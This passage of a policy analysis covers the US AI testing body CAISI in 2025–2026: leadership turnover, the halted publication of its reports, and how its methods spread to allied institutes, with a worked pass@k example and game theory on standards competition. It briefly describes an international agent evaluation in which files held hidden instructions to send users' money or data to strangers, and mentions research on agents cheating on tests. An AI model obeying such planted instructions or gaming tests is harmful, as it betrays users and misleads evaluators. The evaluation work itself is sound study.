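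The change was larger for foreign institutes. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tasked CAISI with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI was also to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, whereas Latonero's job had been to align with them. It would also assess rivals' AI systems for hidden back doors and foreign influence.

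These duties are in tension with technical cooperation, at least with Brussels. If the EU's AI Office found a dangerous flaw in an American model and asked CAISI for a second opinion, it would be showing its evidence to a body instructed to resist European regulation, possibly before deciding whether to fine the developer. UK AISI has less to worry about because it doesn't regulate anyone.

CAISI kept working through 2025 and into 2026 without a prominent director. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) introduced it through its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, and named no director. By then CAISI had evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published research on how AI agents cheat on tests, and drafted guidelines for evaluators. Its listed aims included shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI".

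The next month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had taken office. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his "willingness to serve", which suggests he never started. But MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that officials had asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that he spent four days in the job, and the Associated Press later wrote that he had been hired and then fired. These accounts are compatible if Burns had formally joined but had not finished onboarding.

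Either way, he had no time to change anything. His case matters more for the reported reason, because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts at the time. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies. If the administration excludes former staff of a company it is in dispute with, CAISI has fewer experts to choose from, and foreign testers are more likely to deal with a counterpart who has never worked on such models.

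Fall had a more traditional government background. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. He resigned in July 2026, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had called Fall the next director without mentioning a time limit.

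Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been the acting head since July. He became director of NIST on 30 June and runs both bodies (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, September 2026). His research covered atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that there was still no permanent director, and no appointment had become public by early December.

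The autumn renaming to CAISSI followed Trump's government-wide order on the term "super intelligence" and had little to do with any of these people. By 30 September, the day after the order, NIST had changed the title of its main AI page, first published in 2017, to *Super intelligence*. NASA made the same change to a public explainer, now called *What is Super Intelligence?*

### The publication stop and the White House

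Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's executive order on frontier models, signed a week earlier. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, was one of the officials behind the pause. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

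Holding back some results can be reasonable, because a report that explains exactly how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone do the same. But CAISI could leave out the dangerous details and still publish its overall findings. Some officials also complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests. CAISI had also used them to warn American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and sent copies to five other senior officials,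 including Lutnick. He did not send it to Fall, who was still CAISI's director, or to anyone at NIST. He evidently thought that the White House would make the decision.

Later reporting supports him. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the technology news site The Information. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. That was around April, when Fall took over, so he may never have fully controlled CAISI. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

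The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November may be a looser version of the same plan. The AP, in a story carried by ABC News, also reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. By November, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### How a director's choices could reach allies

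A director probably matters most for trust among technical staff. When two institutes test the same unreleased model, each has to tell the other which attacks worked. A leak could help criminals or embarrass the developer, which might then refuse to share its next model. People take that risk more readily with colleagues they know. People have left CAISI, and it loses some of those relationships whenever a tester leaves.

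Written agreements hold up better. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed UK AISI among CAISI's partners, alongside frontier developers and the federal government's purchasing agency. The terms for this group of agreements included confidential sharing of test results. The British agreement was still in place more than a year after Kelly left, under a president who had revoked the order behind the institute. But a director who disliked such an agreement could get much the same effect as cancelling it by not assigning anyone to the joint work.

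UK AISI was the only foreign body on that list. An institute in Kenya or Singapore that has no similar agreement depends more on what CAISI publishes, so the halt in publication probably hurts it more than it hurts Britain. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, a foreign tester could compare the report with its own results on the same model and perhaps discover that one team had made a mistake. Since June, outsiders have learned of some CAISI findings only through the companies. Anthropic, for example, made public CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards on Fable 5, but a company has less reason to share an opinion that hurts its sales.

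A director can also affect how willing companies are to work with allied institutes. Developers don't want to annoy the American government by sharing models abroad. Someone at CAISI with influence in Washington could tell a company that nobody will object if it sends an unreleased model to London. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director told OpenAI and Anthropic the opposite. Cairncross, who runs that office, had also helped to stop CAISI's reports and was reportedly co-managing the body. His opinion mattered more than Raman's to a company that wanted to know what it could safely share.

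The country that leads the Network can put items on the agenda and decide which disagreements get attention. The United States is generally described as the first chair. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain then became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* mentions no outgoing chair, so it isn't clear whether the United States still held the post or how it came to give it up. The United States remained a member. Britain's institute had only an interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, which suggests that an institute can take on international leadership without a permanent head if its government wants the role and pays for the staff.

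The American institute can also give allied institutes political cover. A minister who wants money for a new testing institute can tell a sceptical finance ministry that the Americans have one too. After June 2025, the finance ministry could answer that the Americans had dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name and told it to promote innovation. There is little direct evidence of this effect because ministers rarely explain their budgets this way in public. Japan still calls its body the AI Safety Institute despite the American change.

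### Did American changes cause the changes abroad?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one, so it cannot have copied the American name. But it could still have been responding to Washington. Trump had been in office for weeks, and Kelly had just left. At a summit in Paris that month, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and both countries had refused to sign the closing declaration. A British minister who wanted to get on with the new administration could guess that it would prefer "security" to "safety". Britain also had its own reasons, since its government wanted the institute to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, which voters understand more easily than the older idea of AI safety.

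The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science six months after the American body changed its name, so imitation is at least possible in this case. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that explained the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

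All three bodies dropped "safety" from their names, but Britain replaced it with security, the United States with standards and innovation, and the Network with measurement and science. If the others had simply been following Washington, "innovation" might have appeared in at least one of their names. The Network's name also looks like a compromise. Its members included the EU, which has a binding AI law, and the United States, which had told its institute to resist foreign regulation. They could agree on measurement without settling their disagreement over regulation.

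In 2026, the treatment of allies did not follow changes of director at CAISI. Under Fall, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers in May and lost permission to publish in June. Under Raman, Britain's access to new models got worse in September and better in October. That year is a better test of a director's influence than Kelly's time in office, because the president stayed the same while the heads of CAISI changed. Kelly's tenure brought agreements, a joint test with Britain and a new international group, which fits the idea that directors matter. But she served almost entirely under Biden and left soon after Trump arrived, so her influence cannot be separated from the president's.

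The administration explains more of the effect on allied institutes than a change of director at CAISI does. Lutnick changed CAISI's mandate at Trump's direction, and White House officials stopped its reports. The August testing framework was also secret, and no director of CAISI could have published it.

Still, officials within the administration disagree. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It also reported that Bessent had persuaded Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, to take seriously what Mythos might do to the financial sector, and that Wiles then helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Another cyber director might have let CAISI keep publishing, or might never have asked companies to make Britain wait. So individuals probably do matter to allies, though in 2026 Cairncross and Bessent mattered more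 than Fall or Raman. Since October they may also need to persuade Jay Clayton, as head of the Super Intelligence Force.

A shared political mood best explains why Britain moved before the American institute did. Governments in several countries had become keener on growth and national security, and less keen on anything that seemed likely to slow technology down. Trump's election was part of that mood, but it also gave other governments a practical reason to join in. Without records of how British ministers made their decision, nobody can say how much they were following Washington and how much they had reached the same view themselves.

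### Independence or influence?

Critics of the new reporting line worry about political interference. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that such institutions need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses about regulation and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

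Foreign testers have reason to worry about which results the United States publishes. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and for publishing the results where appropriate. Budd praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. If the White House allowed reports on Chinese models again but kept those on American models secret, a ministry in Nairobi that relied on the published reports would get a misleading picture of which models were dangerous, even if every report were accurate.

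Supporters of the move answer that CAISI had too little influence where it was. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Events in 2026 give this argument some weight. British officials won back their access in October by dealing with the White House, and a CAISI official working near Cairncross might have told him in September how useful the British tests were. Some also hope the move will bring more money.

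The danger is that Cairncross could influence the testers, rather than the reverse, by telling them what to find. But it is hard to judge a testing body from abroad by its place in government. UK AISI belongs to a government department and answers to ministers, as many public testing bodies do. The American road safety agency is also part of the executive branch, but it publishes its crash-test data, so manufacturers and foreign regulators can check its conclusions. UK AISI published an unflattering account of what went wrong in its own tests in July. That is better evidence of independence than a formal reporting line, and CAISI has been unable to offer anything similar since June.

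Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. That would make it harder for a president to abolish the body or move it into the White House. But unless the law also required CAISI to publish its results, a cyber director could still withhold them from any ally that had no private agreement.

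## How do American testing methods enter other countries' practice?

CAISI stopped publishing reports on AI models in June 2026. A month later, the Network completed its first best practice document, which draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI had issued in January. Foreign testers can therefore learn American methods even while American findings stay secret. The draft's spread abroad is easy to trace because each stage left a public document.

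### From an American draft to a guide for foreign testers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced voluntary draft guidance on 30 January and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance covers tests in which a model works through a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a program marks the answers. CAISI wrote it for technical staff who test AI systems, inside or outside the companies that build them, and drew on its own work with leading American developers.

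In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of Princeton researchers reviewed each practice in the draft. They liked its structure but wanted more on reliability. Their own study, which covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs, found that new models became steadily more accurate between early 2024 and late 2025 but only marginally more reliable. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time may fail on the same tasks in every run, so users can plan around the failures, or it may fail on different tasks each time. The group therefore asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an option.

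CAISI also took its ideas to the Network, whose members are the testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), planned in its founding mission statement to build common testing practices and run joint tests. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of agreement in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed, for example, that evaluators should state in advance what they are testing for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures.

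NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American announcement of the same agreement, had a more competitive tone. It said the consensus reflected CAISI's work, including the January draft, and promised that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. The British account mentioned neither CAISI nor its draft. The San Diego meeting also took place before the draft was published, so CAISI may have drawn ideas from the meeting as well as contributing them.

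The American contribution is clearer in the Network's July best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It cites NIST AI 800-2 about ten times, usually as a source of more detail. The two documents overlap considerably, with some differences.

| | CAISI's draft, January 2026 | The Network's document, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Automated benchmark tests of models and AI agents | Automated tests of models using existing benchmarks; readers go elsewhere for agents |
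| Principles for designing a test | Comparability, closeness to real use, cost control, performance optimisation | Comparability, closeness to real use, cost control |
| Getting the best from a model | One of the design principles above | A section of its own, on capability elicitation |
| Attempts per task | A setting to choose, weighing cost against uncertainty | The same, with a warning that more attempts can change the result |
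| Analysis and reporting | A full part on statistics, sharing data and qualifying claims | Brief advice on uncertainty and record-keeping; no guidance on interpreting results |

Other members shaped the document too. It relies largely on UK AISI's published protocol for elicitation, and refers readers to a guide from Singapore's digital regulator for testing finished applications. It recommends two software tools, Inspect from UK AISI and Moonshot from Singapore. The document gives no advice on testing in different languages, although the members had agreed in February that this mattered.

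UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises companion articles that several members wrote on questions left open in February. Singapore covered testing whole AI systems, such as a customer service assistant with access to company files, where the model is only one component. Canada argued for as much transparency as possible, except about dangerous material such as test questions on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little money or time to work out first which decision their test will inform, then run a cheap test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. According to the full Canadian article, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the EU's AI Office also contributed to the series.

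*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 24 July, recommends CAISI's guidance to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. A Sydney consultancy that checks a model for a bank could now follow CAISI's design principles without opening an American document. However, the page shows only that a government recommended the guidance. A published test that followed it would be better evidence that outside evaluators use it.

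### Why small choices change a result

These documents cover choices that seem routine but can change a model's score substantially. A benchmark cannot show which leading model is most capable if they all answer nearly every question correctly. If a model saw the questions during training, its score partly measures memory. A model with internet access may also look up the answers, and *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) notes that CAISI considers the decision to allow access particularly consequential.

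Inference settings control how the model produces its answers. One is reasoning effort, roughly how much work the model does before it replies. More effort usually improves the score and costs more, especially in advanced mathematics. Results also depend on which company runs the model, because some providers save money by running a compressed version that performs worse. Two testers who report results under the same model name may therefore have tested noticeably different products.

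Long answers are much harder to score than multiple-choice ones. Evaluators often have another AI model mark long answers against a written guide, and the Network advises them to compare a sample of the model's marks with human marks.

During capability elicitation, an evaluator who tries different instructions on the questions used for the final score ends up fitting the instructions to those questions. To prevent this, the Network suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for adjustments, and the rest only for the final score. With 100 questions, that could mean 4 for exploration, 72 for adjustments and 24 for the score. But a score from 24 questions is imprecise, with a standard error of about ten percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark might do better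 to find more questions.

### One model, two success rates

Suppose institutes in two countries test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 30, never solves another 30, and has a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt at any of the remaining 40.

The institute in country A allows one attempt per task. It can expect the model to solve the 30 easy tasks and a fifth of the 40 uncertain ones, or 38 in total. The institute in country B allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works, a measure known as pass@5. The chance that the model fails an uncertain task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. It should therefore solve about 67 percent of the 40 uncertain tasks, or 27, for a total of 57.

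If both countries had a law imposing extra duties on any model that solves at least half of these tasks, the developer would have those duties in country B, where the model scored 57 percent, but not in country A, where it scored 38 percent. The duties would differ even though the model was the same and neither institute made a mistake.

An official in country A also could not work out the five-attempt score from the 38 percent alone. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its score with five attempts would still be 38 percent. If it had a 38 percent chance of solving every task on each attempt, its score would be about 91 percent. To convert one score into the other, the official would need the results of several attempts at each task.

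The measure a law should use depends on the danger it addresses. A criminal who can try to break into a network all night needs only one attempt to work, so testing a model over five or fifty attempts may be fairer. For a hospital that asks a model once for a drug dose, the success rate on a single attempt matters. UK AISI's April result for Claude Mythos Preview was three successes in ten attempts, which someone could report as a 30 percent success rate or as proof that the model can complete the attack.

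If both institutes had followed the Network's advice, they would have published the number of attempts, and readers could have seen why the scores differed. Their scores might still have differed, because the guidance lets each evaluator choose the number. Legislators who write a threshold into law would also have to fix the number of attempts and the other settings. The American threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so a foreign institute that wanted to match it would not know how many attempts the NSA allows.

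### What happened when institutes tested models together?

The Network has also spread methods by testing models jointly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identifies three published exercises and records what each member did in them.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their report included results in Swahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues pointed out that it recorded no African role in analysing them.

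In early 2025, Singapore led the multilingual part of the next exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open-weight models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran all the tests on its own platform and wrote the guide for human markers. Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, which sometimes combined a disclaimer with part of a harmful instruction. The paper's list of participants omits the United States, although Adan and colleagues counted it as taking part.

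The United States was absent from the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. One agent ran on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight one. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests in which a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger.

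The larger model handled an average of about 46 percent of the tasks acceptably, and the smaller one about 23 percent. Even the best results were worse than those for the weakest category in the earlier multilingual exercise, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, and Seah and colleagues warned against comparing them closely. Refusing an innocent request also counted as a failure, so a low score did not always mean that an agent had done harm. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. Each model had only one run in each language, so a gap of two percentage points was a difference of about three tasks.

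The test of the automatic markers may matter more for future practice. Human markers disagreed with one marking model on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23 to 41 percent. The marking models were usually too lenient. In one case, they treated a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that copied an automated test designed in English and used it in Nairobi could therefore easily conclude that a model was safer than it was.

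Members also tried variations. Korea changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on the larger model's safety. France wrote simpler instructions for the marking models, because the original ones required them to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew.

Participants did not all have the same control, though. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the exercise's leaders supplied the scoring method and, according to the reports, ran the tasks. Canada did not run models in any of the exercises either, so money alone does not explain the division of work, and the public records do not show whether the two countries chose these roles. The records do show that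 Singapore had more say than the United States over how the Network tested agents for fraud.

### Mappings, purchasing and security rules

Another American method, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, reached Asia through documents called crosswalks, which match passages of one framework with those of another. NIST published the framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Later that year, NIST and Singapore published a crosswalk between the framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. In 2024 NIST and Japan did the same for Japan's AI guidelines for business.

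A company in Singapore that has already tested its product with AI Verify can use the crosswalk between AI Verify and the NIST framework to show an American customer which parts of the NIST framework it has covered, without repeating the work. Singapore did not have to change its own guidance for this, so a crosswalk shows that two governments wanted their advice to be compatible, but is weak evidence that one copied the other. The crosswalk also helps AI Verify gain recognition in the United States.

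Crosswalks can also go out of date. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed a planned revision that would remove references to misinformation and diversity from the framework. If another government still cared about misinformation, its guidance on the subject would then have no American counterpart. It could keep that guidance or cut it to match the revised framework. Cutting it would be much clearer evidence of American influence than the crosswalk itself.

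Government purchasing can have a stronger effect. NIST reported in early 2026 that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations of AI products that agencies may buy. A foreign company hoping to sell to those agencies would have a commercial reason to learn CAISI's methods.

Security requirements spread in a similar way. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, relies on advanced American chips, which need Washington's approval for export. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), G42's computing environment for regulated technology incorporates NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures written for US federal computer systems. The catalogue covers matters such as who may log in and what records to keep, but does not test how an AI model behaves.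 In February 2026 G42 proposed building on this environment to track where American chips are and who uses them. It offered the system as a blueprint for other members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. If those members adopted it, G42 would be spreading an American security standard to third countries.

American testing methods could enter law through the EU. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test. The Network's document mentions this requirement and gives advice that would help developers meet it. Some of that advice came from CAISI, so developers could use an American method to help meet a European requirement, even while the US government campaigns against European regulation.

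### What counts as influence?

A foreign institute may use an American method because it is good, because it was available before its rivals, or because the institute needs something from Washington. G42's use of SP 800-53 looks like the clearest case of need, though many companies that buy no American chips use the catalogue too. The Network's document is harder to judge, but it follows CAISI on general benchmark practice, Britain on elicitation and Singapore on applications, which suggests that members used whatever good guidance already existed. Members who mainly wanted to please Washington would have had less reason to base the elicitation section on a British protocol.

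Citations are also easy to give. Britain coordinated the Network in 2026 while it was asking the White House for access to American models, and it could credit an American draft without giving anything up. It can also be unclear which country a method comes from. For advice on reading test records, the Network refers readers to a paper that CAISI and UK AISI wrote together.

Better evidence would come from what testers do when their circumstances change. If quality explains the spread, evaluators who compare CAISI's method with a serious rival should keep it because other teams can reproduce its results. If timing explains it, they should keep the method even after a better one appears, perhaps because switching would make their old results useless for comparison. If they adopted it to get access, they should lose interest once access no longer depends on it. Fair tests would include how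 G42 behaves after chip controls are relaxed, and which methods are chosen by institutes outside the Network that have no early access to American models to lose.

Nobody has published such a comparison. The present evidence supports only the claim that CAISI supplied much of the written advice on one common type of test. The Network left out tests of safeguards and of hacking agents, which matter most to the national security officials who now run much of American policy.

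### Do the methods keep spreading when CAISI publishes less?

NIST's work on testing methods has continued so far, at least on paper. The pause in June covered CAISI's reports on particular models, and the January draft stayed available for the Network to use in July. On 24 July, NIST (2026) described a new programme in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on another draft about evaluation methods.

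But the July document drew on work CAISI had done before the pause. CAISI was producing guidance quickly in early 2026. AI 800-3, on the statistics of model tests, came out soon after AI 800-2. In it, NIST used results from 22 frontier models to show how evaluators could measure uncertainty more precisely. AI 800-4 then reviewed the problems of monitoring AI systems after release.

Foreign testers will also find American advice harder to apply as long as CAISI withholds its evaluation reports. They can learn from a guide that they should record every setting, but a full report on a real model shows how an experienced team chose those settings and what went wrong. UK AISI and Singapore still publish such reports. CAISI's halt in publication is also hard to reconcile with the Network's February agreement, in which CAISI and the other members called for transparent methods and results that others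 can check.

The Network plans to focus on agents next. Singapore and Britain have led a joint test of agents, and Singapore has published guidance on governing them. CAISI also has work to contribute, since it has written about agents that cheat on tests and its January draft covers some agent evaluations. But if its newer work stays inside the government, the next document on best practices will probably rely more on British and Singaporean work.

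## Why do states compete over testing standards they would all gain from sharing?

A common standard for testing AI models would save everybody work. Developers could run one set of tests for every market, and institutes in London and Tokyo could compare their results directly. But the country whose methods became the standard would gain more than the others. Its companies would already comply, its testers would already have the tools, and the tests would cover the dangers that worried its own officials. The Network's members agreed fairly easily that testers should describe their methods, because that requires little work, but they would find it far harder to agree on whose test to use to decide whether a model is dangerous.

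### Power and the choice between good agreements

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined a similar problem in broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). Economic theories of international agreements mostly explained how poor information or the difficulty of catching cheats keeps states from making deals that would benefit all of them. Krasner argued that states in these cases could see plenty of workable deals but disagreed over which one to pick. They were choosing a point on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain more without somebody else losing. Better information does not settle that kind of dispute, and relative power mostly decided the ones Krasner studied.

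When states disagreed about basic principles and one side was much stronger, they made no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing. When power was more even, states did agree on rules, because everyone lost without them. Dividing up the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, when new technologies changed what states wanted and their bargaining power.

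American policy on closed models in 2026 resembles the satellite case. The US government ordered a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability without negotiating it with other governments, because it didn't need their consent. Written testing methods are more like the radio spectrum, because a method that only Americans use is less useful to American companies selling abroad. That gives the US government some reason to bargain.

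### A game with two standards

Suppose the United States and a partner each choose between standard A, the American one, and standard B, the partner's. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses A | US 4, partner 2 | US 1, partner 1 |
| United States uses B | US 1, partner 1 | US 2, partner 4 |

If both use A, neither gains by switching alone, since the partner would drop from 2 to 1 and the United States from 4 to 1. The same holds if both use B, so the game has two stable agreements, called Nash equilibria. MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes*, which uses the game's traditional name, describes the problem as selecting an equilibrium, since both players already want to coordinate.

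If the two sides choose at the same time, neither may know which agreement to expect. A third equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, describes this uncertainty. If the United States picks A with probability p, the partner expects a payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from choosing A, and p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, from choosing B. The partner will choose at random only if these payoffs are equal, so p = 3/4. By the same calculation, the partner picks B with probability 3/4.

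Both sides then choose A with probability 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16, and both choose B with the same probability, so they agree only 3/8 of the time. In nine cases out of sixteen, both insist on their own standard and get 1. Each side's expected payoff is 1.75, so either would do better by conceding at the start and taking 2. Governments don't choose standards at random, but each may be unsure how stubborn the other will be, and the result is much the same.

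### How one side gets its way

Publishing first can settle which standard both states use. If the United States publishes A, trains its testers to use it and writes it into contracts before the partner has chosen, the partner will take A, because its payoff is then 2 rather than 1. If the partner had moved first, both would have used B for the same reason. But the first mover has to make its choice hard to reverse, because nobody needs to follow a draft that might be dropped next month. CAISI's January draft, NIST AI 800-2, had some of the advantage of coming first when the Network wrote its own guidance, but both documents leave so many settings open that neither commits anyone to much.

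Making access conditional on A changes the payoffs. Suppose the partner may test new American models early only if it uses A, and early testing is worth 4 to it. Using A now brings it 6 if the United States also uses A and 5 if not. Using B still brings 1 if the United States uses A and 4 if it uses B. The partner should choose A whatever it expects the United States to do, so agreement on B is no longer stable. If early testing were worth only 2, a partner that expected the United States to accept B would still do better with B, which would bring 4 rather than 3. Access has to be worth more than 3 to make A the better choice in both cases.

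A threat to remove the partner's existing access leads to the same choice but leaves the partner worse off. If losing access lowers its payoffs from B by 4, to −3 and 0, it chooses A and gets 2 instead of 6. Britain would face a threat rather than an offer, because UK AISI had access before the disputes of 2026. There is no public evidence that Washington has made access conditional on using a particular testing standard, and its September request to the companies was only about who tested first.

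The stronger side may not need to offer or threaten anything, because a player with a good fallback can hold out. Henry Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, recalls that Jack Knight used games of this kind to argue that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists think. If the United States got 3 instead of 1 when the standards differed, it would never accept B, which gives it 2. The partner, still facing a choice between 2 and 1, would give in. A large home market with many leading developers gives the United States something like this advantage. Good Chinese open-weight models could improve the partner's fallback too, and if that also reached 3, each side would keep its own standard.

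### Where the game is too simple

Real governments can use different standards and still accept each other's results, an arrangement called mutual recognition. If this raised the payoff from differing to 2.5 each, both would keep their own standard whatever the other did. Together they would get 5, less than the 6 from a common standard, but neither government would have to give in. Mutual recognition is harder for AI tests because their results do not convert easily. The earlier example of one model with two success rates shows why a regulator might refuse to recognise a foreign score.

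The game also leaves out the possibility that a bad shared standard could leave both countries worse off than having none, because every tester who followed it would miss the same danger. For example, everyone who relied on the lenient AI markers from the Network's joint test would have overrated the same agents, while a country that had kept a different method might have noticed the error. Some disagreement between testers is therefore useful, at least while the methods are new.

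When more than two countries are involved, they may join whichever group is larger. If eight institutes use A, a ninth that prefers B may still gain more by using A, because it can then compare results with the other eight. Countries can also split a standard into parts. The Network did something like this in its document, which followed CAISI on benchmark practice and UK AISI on capability elicitation.

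### Why does a powerful country lose in a standards committee?

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that the strongest state does not win most contests over standards in private standards bodies, contrary to what Krasner's argument suggests. Their book on three of these bodies draws on a survey of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews, and they summarise it in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). Two of the three, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods. The third writes accounting rules.

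Influence in international standards bodies depended on learning about new projects early and speaking with one voice. Büthe and Mattli, in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, explain that ISO and IEC procedures reward a country whose experts arrive early and do not contradict each other. European countries did this well for products, and their interests tended to prevail there. American institutions did it well for finance but poorly for products, so the United States usually won in finance and lost in products.

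The disagreement with Krasner is smaller than it looks, because he studied bargaining between governments, which can threaten to walk away or act alone. A delegate who missed the first year of drafting in a technical committee has little such leverage. Governments therefore have reason to care where a standard is written as well as what it contains. Whether CAISI can fulfill its mandate to secure American dominance of international AI standards may depend less on the strength of American models than on whether it can keep experienced people on the committees for several years.

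#### ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

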